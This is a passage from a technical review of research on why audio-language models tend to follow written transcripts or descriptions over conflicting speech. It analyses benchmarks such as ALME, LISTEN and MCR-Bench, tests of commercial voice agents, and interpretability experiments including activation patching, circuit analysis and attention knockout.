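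Züfle and colleagues attribute the second case to training data with too few examples in which the voice affects the quality of a translation. Billa similarly concludes that training objectives, not architectures, keep speech language models from using the vocal cues they retain.

These probes don't show whether SONAR preserves the words well enough to correct a transcript. Züfle and colleagues probed for grammatical features such as tense, and for whether a sentence contained any name, date or number. Models with text did better than speech-only ones on every probe, and SONAR did better than Whisper. But detecting that a sentence contains a number is much easier than telling "fifteen" from "fifty".

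### A speech language model that responds to audio

Züfle and colleagues ran the same tests on Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts text and audio. With speech as its only source, it scored 32.0, and giving it the wrong audio lowered the score by 28.1 points. After further training on the task, it scored 40.1, and the wrong audio lowered the score by 25.5 points. These drops show that the model used the content of the recordings.

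The further-trained model scored 49.9 with both speech and text and 47.1 with text alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Swapping both channels lowered its score by 39.2 points, but Züfle and colleagues didn't swap them one at a time, so the loss might come entirely from the text. Results with ASR transcripts give some indirect evidence on this. The model lost 4.6 points with both channels and 3.8 with text alone, so speech was no more helpful when the text was worse.

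The model responded to the audio, but not to the speaker's voice. Probes could recover the speaker's gender from the model's internal vectors, but the model usually gave both translations in a pair the same score, and a prompt telling it to listen for gender or prosody did not consistently improve the results. Because ties count as wrong, its accuracy was far below 50%.

Swapping one recording for another changes the words, the speaker and the tone at once, so a large loss doesn't show which of them the model was using. Replacing a recording with one of the same sentence in another voice or tone would separate the effect of the words from the effects of the speaker and tone.

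### What a swap test can't detect

If the transcript is good, swapping the audio does little harm to a model that can't use speech, but it also does little harm to one that would use speech if the text got worse. The earlier example with two noisy numbers shows this exactly. With weights a on text and b on speech, and text noise of variance v, swapping the speech value gives an average error of

(1 − a)² + a²v + 2b²

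The model trained on the labelled mix changes its weights when the text is noisy, but the model trained only on clean text does not.

| Training | Text in the test | Error with correct speech | Error with swapped speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | Clean | 0.0098 | 0.0102 |
| Labelled mix | Noisy | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| Clean text only | Noisy | 0.961 | 0.962 |

The two models give identical results on clean text. On noisy text, replacing the speech input more than doubles the error of the model that has learned to use speech as a backup, but barely affects the other model.

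*Vision Matters When It Should* reports a test of this kind with pictures. Models trained on ordinary captions translated sentences with ambiguous verbs about as well with the wrong pictures as with the right ones, although the right pictures should help. They hadn't learned to use pictures when the text was ambiguous, but the test was somewhat unfair because some of the verb senses were rare or absent in training. By contrast, one of the models trained on captions without gendered words chose the right gender for 80.9% of sentences with the correct pictures and 64.4% with the wrong ones, compared with 73.9% for a text-only model.

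Caglayan and colleagues blanked out words in training as well as in testing, so their trials don't show whether a model trained on complete captions could use the image when words were missing.

Züfle and colleagues report two results with worse text, one from the comparison with ASR transcripts and one from the swaps. In the swaps, when the transcript was wrong, the correct audio raised the smaller model's score only from 8.0 to 8.6, and the larger model scored slightly lower with the correct audio than with the wrong audio. Both results suggest that the models don't fall back on the speech when the text is poor. But a random transcript is a complete, fluent sentence that contradicts the recording, so the models might have been able to use the speech if the transcript had been blank. The most useful further test would be to swap the audio while the model has an ASR transcript.

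In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) deliberately degraded the text while leaving the speech intact. They found that a translation model with access to both got worse at almost the same rate as a cascade.

Swap tests also can't show when or why a model came to neglect speech. The smaller SpeechCOMET started from a model already trained to judge translations from text, so joint training may have done little to develop its use of speech. The version that started without this training would be a fairer test of whether joint training itself leads to neglect, but Züfle and colleagues don't report swapping its speech and text inputs separately. Earlier training can't be the whole explanation, since the speech-only SONAR model had no earlier training on text translations and still made little use of the audio.

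## Giving a model speech and text that disagree

A conflict test usually involves changing a single detail, such as a number, and asking the model about it, whereas a swap test replaces a whole channel. In some conflict tests, the speech and text disagree about which words a person said, as when the caller's fifteen boxes become fifty in the transcript. Most conflict tests concern how the person said the words.

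### Conflicts over a single word

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested four audio-language models on ALME, a set of 57,602 items in eight languages. Each item starts from a recording in Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. A program made one change to the transcript, either altering a number, adjective, or time expression, or adding or removing "not". In one item, the recording contains "his three daughters" and the transcript "his two daughters". The model receives both, with a question about the number of daughters and the choices "three" and "two". The prompt warns that the transcript may be wrong and tells the model to answer from the audio.

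The text dominance ratio is the share of valid answers that follow the text:

text dominance ratio = text answers / (text answers + audio answers)

The ratio was 16.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for GPT-4o, 48.8% for Ultravox and 63.2% for Qwen2-Audio. For changed numbers, as in the caller's order, it ranged from 14.4% for Gemini to 63.3% for Qwen2-Audio. All four models followed the text most often when the transcript had an extra "not".

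To test whether the models were bad at following such instructions, Billa replaced the recordings with transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper. Gemini and GPT-4o received two conflicting texts, with the same advice about which one to trust. Gemini followed the wrong text in only 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%. GPT-4o was better than Gemini at choosing between two texts and worse at choosing audio over text, so the two abilities seem to be at least partly separate.

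The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. For the test with two texts, Billa counted only the 93% of items in which Whisper had transcribed the key word correctly. The audio test included every item, whether or not the model could recognise the word. A fairer comparison would include only items that the model answers correctly from the audio alone.

Gemini, GPT-4o and Ultravox followed the text more often in Chinese conflicts than in English ones. Gemini followed it in 31.8% of Chinese conflicts and 8.1% of English ones, and GPT-4o in 42.8% and 11.3%. Ultravox showed a smaller difference. Qwen2-Audio followed the text more often in English (69.2%) than in Chinese (56.2%). Replacing the volunteers' voices with synthetic speech changed the overall ratios by at most about four percentage points.

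### How much could poor recognition explain?

Billa argues that poor speech recognition isn't why the models follow the text. Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the audio alone, compared with 93.9% from Whisper's transcripts, but it followed the wrong text in 16.6% of conflicts. Poor recognition can't explain all of those errors, but it could explain some of them.

Billa doesn't estimate how much of the text dominance comes from poor recognition, but the published accuracies give a rough upper limit. If a model either recognises the key word or has no idea what it was, then with audio alone it guesses between the two choices on the words it misses and is right half the time. The share of missed words is therefore twice its error rate. If it also follows the text on every missed word when speech and text conflict, poor recognition explains a text dominance ratio of at most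 twice the audio-only error rate.

| Model | Error with audio alone | Most that poor recognition explains | Text dominance ratio | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 5.6% | 16.6% | 11.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 14.6% | 23.2% | 8.6 points |
| Ultravox | 17.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 13.2 points |
| Qwen2-Audio | 22.1% | 44.2% | 63.2% | 19.0 points |

All four models followed the text more often than this limit, which supports Billa's view that something besides poor recognition is involved. But the calculation rules it out as the main cause only for Gemini. In the other three models, it could account for 63% to 73% of the text answers.

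The limit is probably too high for Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. They made about as many errors with only a correct transcript, so many of their errors probably come from misunderstanding the question.

For all four models, though, the limit could also be too low, because recognition can be uncertain. Suppose that on some items a model is 80% sure of what the recording contains. It is wrong on a fifth of them with audio alone, but in a conflict it might reasonably follow the text on all of them, which is five times the audio-only error. If all of Gemini's errors were of this kind, uncertain recognition could explain a ratio of 14%. A better test would use only items that the model answers correctly and confidently from the audio alone. Billa asked the models for a confidence figure with every answer, so this might be possible with the existing responses.

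The same calculation shows how much of the difference between languages poorer recognition could explain. For Gemini, the limit rises only from 4.6% in English to 7.6% in Chinese, while the ratio rises by almost 24 points. Most of that difference must therefore have another cause, unless Gemini is much less certain of what it recognises in Chinese. For GPT-4o, the limit rises from 7.4% to 28.0%, so poorer recognition could explain about two-thirds of the difference between English and Chinese.

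### Changing the prompt

Billa also tried different prompts with Gemini on the English and Japanese items. The table gives the text dominance ratio for each.

| What the prompt tells the model | English | Japanese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors; answer from the audio | 8.1% | 30.2% | 19.0% |
| The transcript is deliberately corrupted | 2.0% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Ignore the transcript completely | 3.8% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
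| Transcribe the audio first, then answer from that | 19.2% | 47.4% | 33.0% |

The drop to 3.8% isn't good evidence that Gemini made more use of the audio. Each question has two choices, and the transcript contains one of them, so a model warned that the transcript is corrupted can pick the other without using the recording. Giving the same warning with correct transcripts would test for this, because a model that just picks the choice missing from the transcript would get nearly every question wrong.

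The rise to 33.0% is surprising, because writing down the speech should help a model that has trouble using it. Billa suggests that transcribing makes the model rely even more on text. A more mundane possibility is that Gemini confused the transcription it was supposed to produce with the text already labelled "Transcript" in the prompt. Billa's standard instructions also allow only a short structured response that begins with the answer, so if they applied here, Gemini had nowhere to write a transcription first.

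### Training on conflicts

Billa then trained Ultravox further on data that was half conflicts and half correct transcripts. One version changed only the adapter, and the other changed only the language model, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights as they are. The conflicts in training came from changed numbers and adjectives, while those in the test came from the other kinds of change.

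| Version | Text dominance ratio | Accuracy with audio alone | Accuracy with audio and correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Adapter trained | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Language model trained | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

Billa concludes that the choice between speech and text depends more on the language model than on the adapter. But both kinds of training reduced accuracy with audio alone almost to the 50% expected from guessing, which makes this conclusion less certain. After adapter training, the model may have followed the text more often because it could no longer use the speech.

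The other version's results are harder to explain. It was right in about 75% of conflicts but on only 56.3% of questions with audio alone. Every training example had a transcript, so the model may have needed one to make sense of the speech. It may also have learned to reject the transcript whenever the prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong, without using the audio. That could have happened if the training examples followed the same pattern as Billa's standard prompts, where only the conflicts come with this warning.

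The results by language make that shortcut somewhat less likely. A rule based on the warning should help in any language the model reads well, but training the language model lowered the ratio from 37.4% to 7.6% in English and only from 56.9% to 49.8% in Chinese. Putting the same warning on correct and incorrect transcripts would show whether the model uses the shortcut.

Neither version shows whether training on clean transcripts makes a model neglect speech. To test this, Billa would have had to train a third version only on recordings with correct transcripts and see whether its text dominance ratio went up.

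### When the text describes a sound

An earlier test, MCR-Bench, used written descriptions instead of transcripts. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 items on everyday sounds, emotions in speech, and vocal noises such as laughter. Each recording came with a true, false or irrelevant description. The prompt mentioned all three possibilities but didn't tell the model to prefer the audio.

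On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen2-Audio was 87.5% accurate without a description, 100% with a true one and 1.5% with a false one. An irrelevant description lowered its accuracy only to 75.5%, so most of the drop with false descriptions came from their content. Audio-Flamingo2 was less affected by false descriptions than the other models, but its accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 35.3%.

The main measure, the text influence rate, compares a model's answers with and without the description. For false descriptions, it counts the answers that change from right to wrong. The published formula divides that count by the total number of items, but the reported figures must be shares of the answers that were right without the description. Qwen-Audio-Chat, for instance, has a rate of 98.3%, although it answered only 87.8% of the questions correctly without a description.

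Under that reading, the rate excludes items that the model got wrong from the audio alone, whereas ALME's ratio includes them. The rate therefore partly controls for poor recognition, though the model may have guessed some of the remaining items correctly. Qwen2-Audio's rate of 98.3% on everyday sounds is then fairly strong evidence that text can override usable audio. It isn't directly comparable with the same model's 63.2% on ALME, where the prompt included an instruction to trust the audio.

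### Why ordinary emotion tests miss the problem

In most collections of emotional speech, the words and the voice express the same emotion. As *DEAF* (2026) puts it, "a sad speaker says sad things". A model that converts the speech into words and uses only the words can therefore do well on an ordinary emotion test. Training on such data also does little to make a model learn about tone.

*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic speech to separate tone from words. Three speech synthesisers read 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. Four audio-language models received the recordings without a transcript and had to name the emotion from the tone alone.

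For sentences that named an emotion, Audio Flamingo 3's answers matched the words at least 93.5% of the time and the voice at most 28.8% of the time, whichever synthesiser was used. A model that always followed the words would match the voice 25% of the time, because one in four readings has a tone that matches the words. Corrêa and colleagues also measured association across all four models using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.65 between the answers and the words, and 0.08 between the answers and the voice.

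The recordings were part of the problem. People identified the intended emotion in only 39% to 62% of the synthetic clips, depending on the synthesiser, compared with 71% of the human recordings. But a recogniser trained on sound alone was right about half the time, so the clips did contain usable information. When the sentences were neutral, none of the four models identified the emotion in the voice more than 41.3% of the time, so they may be poor at recognising tone even when the words don't suggest another emotion.

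Spoken words can also override other sounds. In *One Waveform, Two Stories*, Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026) mixed recordings of events such as a barking dog with a voice that named the right event or a different one. Five models were 24.8 to 46.5 points less accurate at identifying the event when the voice contradicted it. The models had no written transcript here either, so a preference for written text over audio can't be the whole explanation.

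#### Adding a transcript to emotional speech

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested models on emotional speech with and without a transcript. Their benchmark, LISTEN, includes neutral sentences in an emotional voice, sentences whose words and voice agree, sarcastic lines from television, and sounds without words, such as sighs. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

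| Model | Neutral words: audio | Neutral words: audio and transcript | Sarcasm: audio | Sarcasm: audio and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 38.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 |

When the words were neutral, adding the transcript sharply lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy, even though the recording already contained the same words. This is good evidence that written text can weaken the effect of a voice. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, so this doesn't happen in every model.

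The sarcasm results don't fit the paper's general conclusion that words dominate. Words and voice conflict in the sarcastic clips, yet the transcript made none of the models less accurate. The scores are also hard to interpret, because always choosing the most common emotion would score 39.0%. The models chose "ridicule" or "frustration" for many of the clips, so they seem to have recognised the sarcasm without identifying the exact emotion. There were only about 127 sarcastic clips, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 5.7 points is about seven clips.

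No model scored above 22.7% on sighs, laughter and other wordless sounds, whereas always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 32.6%. Weak recognition of emotion in sound seems to be a large part of the problem, as in Corrêa and colleagues' tests with neutral sentences.

*DEAF* separates the effect of spoken words from that of a misleading prompt by testing each alone and then both together. This design is useful, but the main score isn't, because a low score could mean either that a model is nearly perfect or that it mostly follows the words. The score combines accuracy with how often a model's answer is judged right for one recording and wrong for the other, when one recording matches the words and the other conflicts with them. A perfect model is right on both, so it scores 0, as does a model that always follows the words.

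#### Clips selected because the words mislead

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Misleads*, wrote 501 questions about recorded conversations, such as whether a speaker was hesitant or frustrated. In 333 of them, the transcript suggests a plausible wrong answer. Models that accept audio chose this answer 29.7% to 39.9% of the time, compared with 34.5% to 45.0% for language models given only the transcript, so the audio seems to have helped a little. But the best audio model answered 46.8% of these questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47.7% correctly from the transcript alone. The two groups contain different language models, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of audio.

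Lu and colleagues also used speech software to write descriptions of features such as pitch, pauses and emotion. With these descriptions, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 43.2%, while Sonnet 4.5's rose by only 2.8 points. A language model may use information about a voice more easily when it is written down, much as the models in ALME chose better between two texts. The software may also have extracted cues that the audio models' encoders lose.

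*Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drops in accuracy. Three models classified a speaker's sentiment as positive or negative from muted video clips. Adding the transcript lowered their accuracy by 46.1 to 53.1 points. Because the models received no audio, the result applies to faces and gestures, not voices.

The researchers had also selected the 620 clips for their misleading words. They kept a clip only if most of four text-only language models misread its transcript and most of three annotators judged the full clip correctly, so a large drop was to be expected. A high score on these clips would also prove little, because reversing every answer of a text-only model gives 94.4% accuracy. Wang, Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested models on 280 clips in which the words pointed to the right answer and a facial expression or gesture was misleading.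 On those clips, reversing the text-only answers gave 0.7% accuracy.

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to a fused speech system. The researchers trained a small language model on text, audio and video features for sentiment analysis, removing some channels at random during training. On four test collections, the model was right in 90% to 98% of cases where the channels agreed and in 17% to 59% of cases where the text was misleading. When the researchers removed the text, it was right in 63% to 87% of those misleading cases. The model could evidently use the other channels but gave the text too much weight, even though it had often trained without text. Much of the useful evidence may have been visual, since video alone was enough to get 55% to 84% of these cases right.

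Circuit studies such as *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) and *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) examine how a model comes to favor the text over the speech, which none of these accuracy tests explains.

### Current commercial systems

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the commercial models in Billa's test, are now old. I found no test like ALME on current commercial models, though recent tests have examined whether voice systems respond to how people speak.

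In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) simulated phone calls with OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher, and a crying caller insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs. In another, a caller sounded frightened while authorising a bank transfer of $8,400, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs. They also signed up a sarcastic volunteer in every run.

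Three of the four systems could usually recognise the same tones when the researchers asked about them directly, so the problem was mostly in how the systems used that information. When given a stronger instruction not to act on the words alone, the systems escalated 15 of 20 calls from frightened callers but kept only one of 20 crying callers on the line. The voices were synthetic, and five runs of the same scripted scenario are much less informative than calls from five different people.

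*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) covered more situations, testing 28 systems on 183 scenarios. In each scenario, the caller's words stay the same, but a change in the audio changes the right action. For example, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The rules for utilities require the system to put the disconnection on hold. The four leading systems all recognised the beeping, but none of them did this.

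Mangla compared each system's performance on audio with its performance on a transcript of the same call. To pass, a system had to show a larger difference than a cascade, whose language model gets only the words. Of the 23 systems this test applied to, 11 passed. Neither of OpenAI's two systems passed, and only one of seven production systems for live conversation did.

When the audio called for a protective action, the 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for the cascade. They don't seem to ignore the audio entirely, but they may partly lack knowledge of how to respond to it. In scenarios that stated the relevant rule, 18 of the 23 systems did better than the words alone would allow, but only one did when the rule was left unstated. In Bartelds and colleagues' scenarios, too, the basic prompt didn't tell the systems to act on the caller's tone.

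Most of Mangla's recordings were synthetic, and their quality is uncertain. For 247 of the 309 scored recordings, no person had rated whether the intended cue was audible. A Gemini model approved these, and its ratings matched people's on only a third of the 61 clips used to check it.

### From built conflicts to ordinary use

These tests show what a model does when speech and text conflict, but not how often they conflict. I found no study of recorded conversations with deployed assistants. In the closest study, *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) looked for mismatches that already existed in acted sentences, television dialogue and unscripted online videos. They scored the emotional tone of the words and the voice separately and used the distance between the two scores to measure conflict.

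OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 received both the recordings and the transcripts. Its odds of naming the wrong emotion were 1.15 to 1.25 times as high with each additional standard deviation of conflict. An odds ratio of 1.2 would raise an error rate of 40% to about 44%, a far smaller effect than in the selected clips. On the unscripted videos, the effect was just as large when the model received only the transcript, so a high conflict score there may just mean the sentence is hard to judge. Two other models showed no clear effect on those videos.

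For conflicts over words, Billa's figures allow a rough estimate of when a transcript does more harm than good. Let q be the share of transcripts that get the key word wrong:

error with transcript = (1 − q) × error with correct text + q × text dominance ratio

GPT-4o's error was 7.3% with audio alone and 1.4% with audio and a correct transcript. By this formula, transcripts would help it if fewer than about 27% of them had the key word wrong. For Gemini, which was very accurate with audio alone, the threshold is about 4%. Whisper got the key word wrong in 6.7% of the ALME recordings, so its transcripts would probably help GPT-4o and slightly harm Gemini, even though GPT-4o followed wrong text more often. A high text dominance ratio therefore doesn't by itself mean that a system would do better without transcripts.

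The formula treats Whisper's mistakes like ALME's artificial changes, which is probably too optimistic. ALME changed words without regard to how clear the recording was. Real recognisers make more errors when the sound is poor, so the speech is often least useful when the text is wrong. Recognisers also tend to confuse words that sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", which are much harder to tell apart by ear than "three" and "two".

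ALME also covers only cases in which the audio is right. In real use, a caller might misremember a number that is correct in a written record, and a model that always followed the speech would then wrongly ignore the record. A model in ALME also can't point out the disagreement, because it has to choose one of two answers. If an order has "fifteen" in the recording and "fifty" in the transcript, the best response may be to ask the caller which number is right.

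## Inside the model: is the speech missing or overruled?

When a caller says "fifteen" and the model answers "fifty", its internal vectors may not have captured the difference between the two words, or they may have captured it and the model followed the transcript anyway. The first fault calls for a better speech encoder, and the second for a better way to resolve conflicts between speech and text. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish the two, so researchers have started to record and alter the activity inside audio-language models.

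The language model in these systems is a stack of layers (32 in Qwen2-Audio, the model used in most of these studies). Each token, whether a piece of text or a short stretch of sound, has its own position, and every layer computes a new vector for every position. Attention copies information only from earlier positions to later ones. The answer comes from the vector at the last position.

### Taking away only the text

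One useful comparison needs no access to these vectors. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, gave five models the same recording and question twice, once with a text that contradicted the recording and once without it. For each run, they computed how strongly the model preferred the answer in the recording:

M = log P(answer in the audio) − log P(answer in the text)

In an "arbitration reversal", M is positive without the text and negative with it. This happened in 64.1% of cases, averaged over four tasks: vocal noises such as coughs, emotions in speech, yes-or-no questions about sounds, and the English part of ALME (Billa's test with altered transcripts).

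That average is hard to interpret without a baseline. M compares only two answers, so a model that extracted nothing useful from the audio would still favor the audio's answer about half the time when the text was absent. If it always chose the text's answer once the text was added, about 50% of cases would be reversals. The rate for emotions was 56.6%, only slightly higher.

The ALME results are much stronger. The last column below uses the rough limit from the previous section, which is twice the error rate with audio alone.

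| Model | Right with audio alone | Followed the wrong transcript | Most that poor recognition explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.0% | 62.5% | 8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.5% | 57.0% | 3 points |
| Voxtral Small | 96.5% | 72.0% | 7 points |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.0% | 75.0% | 2 points |
| Kimi-Audio | 92.5% | 61.5% | 15 points |

On these 200 English items, all five models recognised nearly all the key words and still followed the wrong transcript in most conflicts, so poor recognition explains very little of the result. In Billa's own test, across eight languages, it could have explained up to 44 of Qwen2-Audio's 63 points.

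### Swapping activity between runs

Activation patching tests whether specific internal activity causes an answer. The experimenter saves a vector from one run of the model and writes it into the matching place in a second run, which then continues. Gao and colleagues copied vectors from the run without the text into the run with it, using only cases in which the text had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Patching the last position restored the audio's answer in 81% of cases on average, with 88% on ALME and 50% for emotions. Patching the audio positions never restored it.

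They take this as a sign that the fault arises near the point where the model produces its answer, not in perception. But in the prompt they show, the recording comes before the text. Since information only moves from earlier positions to later ones, the audio's vectors are the same in both runs, and swapping them couldn't have changed anything. Patching the last position in the last layer would also succeed almost automatically, because the model produces the answer directly from that vector. It is more informative that the patch already worked in the middle-to-late layers.

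In Qwen2-Audio, probes on the vocal noises recovered the audio's answer 87% to 91% of the time at every depth, with or without the conflicting text. But when a probe trained on runs without the text was tested on runs with it, its accuracy was 79% in the first eight layers, 34% in the next eight and 9% in the last eight. Guessing among the six possible answers would give about 17%. The below-chance score in the last layers suggests that the part of the vector that normally holds the model's answer held the text's answer instead, while the audio's answer survived elsewhere in the vector.

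Gao and colleagues also built a correction that needs no training. It runs the model with and without the text and shifts the scores towards the run without it:

corrected score = score with text + α × (score without text − score with text)

The factor α lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the two runs agree and otherwise grows with the model's confidence in its answer from audio alone. The correction raised the share of answers that followed the audio by 52.6 points on average outside the emotion task, but by 8.9 points on emotions, where the models often couldn't work out the right answer from the audio. It also assumes that a confident answer from the audio should always override the text.

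### Separate circuits and back-patching

*Who Wins the Conflict?* rebuilt ALME with synthetic voices, so that either the speech or the text could carry the altered sentence, and tested Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. It looked for circuits, sets of attention heads and neurons that are enough to perform a task, by estimating how much the answer would change if each component's activity were replaced with its activity from a run with the altered sentence. The 20% of components with the largest estimated effects in Qwen2-Audio, and the top 10% in Ultravox, reproduced at least 80% of the full effect.

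In Qwen2-Audio, the circuits for text and audio shared almost no components at the positions of the transcript and the recording, but they overlapped heavily at the question and the answer. The vectors for the two channels also became more similar in deeper layers. In Ultravox, the circuits shared many components even at the transcript and the recording.

When the researchers held the text circuit at its average activity, Qwen2-Audio followed the audio in 85% of number conflicts instead of 44%, and Ultravox in 95% instead of 18%. They conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. The experiment shows that the models could have used the audio, but it doesn't establish suppression, because a model that simply added the evidence from both channels and chose the answer with the larger total would behave the same way. In the late-fusion example with the caller's order, the text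 outweighed the speech without weakening it.

Input order also affected Qwen2-Audio, which followed the transcript in about 70% of conflicts when the transcript came after the recording, but in only about half when it came first. Ultravox favoured the text in either order.

Back-patching is meant to strengthen the audio. It takes the audio's vectors from a late layer, feeds them into an earlier one and reruns the model from there, so the middle layers process the audio again in a more developed form. This raised the average share of answers that followed the audio from 0.35 to 0.46, with Qwen2-Audio rising from 0.30 to 0.46 and Ultravox from 0.41 to 0.48. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at about 0.92 when the audio and text agreed, so back-patching hadn't just made it guess.

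The gains depended on choosing the layers separately for each language and type of change. With one fixed route, from layer 31 to layer 3, Qwen2-Audio's average gain fell from 0.16 to 0.06, and its English results were slightly worse than without patching. With human instead of synthetic voices, the average gain was 0.13 for Qwen2-Audio and only 0.02 for Ultravox.

A later attempt to replicate back-patching failed. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* applied it to Qwen2-Audio on 300 English items, and the share of audio answers rose only from 20.7% to 21.3%. The paper compares this with the original gain of 16 points, an average over eight languages. The original gain in English was 10 points, but the replication's confidence interval, whose upper end is 4 points, excludes that too. The replication used a different speech synthesiser, and the researchers suspect that the method is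 sensitive to such details. It is therefore doubtful that back-patching fixes the problem reliably, and its successes are weak evidence about how these models resolve conflicts between speech and text.

### Blocking attention to a false description

The same researchers were mainly interested in voices. Their conflicting texts are false descriptions, such as a statement that the speaker is a man when the recording is of a woman, and the prompt warns that the description may not match the audio. The mean text-dominance rate over six models was 0.78, or 0.86 without the sarcasm items. (The average leaves out SALMONN, one of the six, because the researchers had scored its answers differently.)

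Some text dominance probably occurs because the model can't recognize emotion in speech. With eight emotions to choose from, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. From the audio alone, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Phi-4-multimodal and SALMONN scored between 9.9% and 15.0%. Phi-4 followed the false description in 93% of emotion conflicts, but it had almost no other usable information about the emotion. The other three models scored between 50% and 61% from the audio alone, so their text dominance is better evidence that text can override a voice.

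The researchers then traced the conflict inside one of those three, Qwen2-Audio. A probe identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from layer 13 of the speech encoder onward, and that information was still present after the adapter. Yet the text contributed about 18 times as much to the decision as the audio, according to a gradient-based estimate of what patching would do. When the researchers made the audio's vectors five times their normal size, the model still followed the text, and its accuracy on items it could normally answer fell from 100% to 10%.

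Attention knockout stops some token positions from attending to others. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the false description, the model still followed the description. When they stopped every position after the description from attending to it, text dominance fell from 98% to 15% for emotion and from 93% to 28% for gender. Information from the description must therefore have reached the answer through the tokens in between, which held the question and the answer options. But blocking every later position comes close to deleting the description, and in the emotion task it cut accuracy on the control items from 100% to 37%.

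A narrower block worked better. The researchers had the model describe the speaker in its own words and blocked the false description only in layers 10 to 21. The share of answers that repeated the false label fell from 100% to 38% for emotion and to 43% for gender. Accuracy rose on items where the description and the audio agreed, and it stayed the same when the model had the description but no audio. The model could therefore still use the description, but followed it less often when it contradicted the voice. Blocking only the late layers had no such effect.

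These middle layers roughly match the ones in which Gao and colleagues' transferred probe stopped working. Their patching also hints that the text's influence passes through other tokens. Replacing the conflicting text's own vectors restored the audio's answer at the first layer but not at layer 16. Patching the last position at layer 16 restored it in only 7% of cases, so by then the influence was apparently in tokens between the text and the last position. However, patching the question and instruction tokens restored nothing, which doesn't fit this explanation.

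Other models may resolve conflicts at different depths. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes the DeSTA models as mixing audio and text gradually and the Qwen models as mixing them late, but its experiments included no conflicting inputs.

The knockout paper acknowledges that its experiments traced only one model, with acted English speech and two kinds of conflict, and that its tests with free descriptions used few items. The block also applies whether the description is true or false. The experiments didn't include unclear recordings, where a reliable description ought to override the speech.

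### Low attention is not the same as neglect

Attention is simpler to measure than any of this. Wu and colleagues computed their ratio of text to non-text attention per token for audio and four other kinds of input. In the last two layers, it was 158 for video in VideoLLaMA3-7B, 33 for images in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 3.5 for time series, 1.2 for audio and 0.2 for graphs (data about networks of connected items).

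The ratio can be high even when the video receives much of the total attention. The video model had about 15 text tokens and 2,300 video tokens, so the video received about half of all the attention. The ratio can also change substantially with little change in accuracy. When Wu and colleagues removed all but the most informative 10% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ratio fell from 15.6 to 3.5, while accuracy went from 33.2% to 33.7%.

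Wu and colleagues also sorted LLaVA's questions by this ratio. In the fifth of questions with the highest ratio, removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10%. They see this as a sign that the model gives images too little attention where it needs them most. But the drop also means the model was using the image on those questions, so a channel can get little attention per token and still have a large effect on accuracy.

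The reverse also happens. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Qwen2-Audio gave an audio token more than six times as much attention as a text token when it produced its answer, yet it followed the text in most conflicts. Measuring attention only at the last step also misses information that moved between tokens earlier, as the false descriptions did.

### A signal spread over many tokens

Models can do worse with speech than with text even when no text contradicts the speech. In *Anatomy of the Modality Gap*, Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions as speech and as text, and compared the vectors layer by layer. Spoken questions lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 6.7 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 13.8 points in MiniCPM-o.

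In the early layers, the speech vectors did not resemble the text vectors from any layer. In the middle layers they became loosely similar to text, with each speech layer matching about six text layers almost equally well. Late in the network, written questions led to one clear answer, but with spoken questions the right answer was often not separated from its strongest competitor. Even at the end of Qwen2.5-Omni, the speech vectors for the knowledge test most resembled text vectors from six layers earlier.

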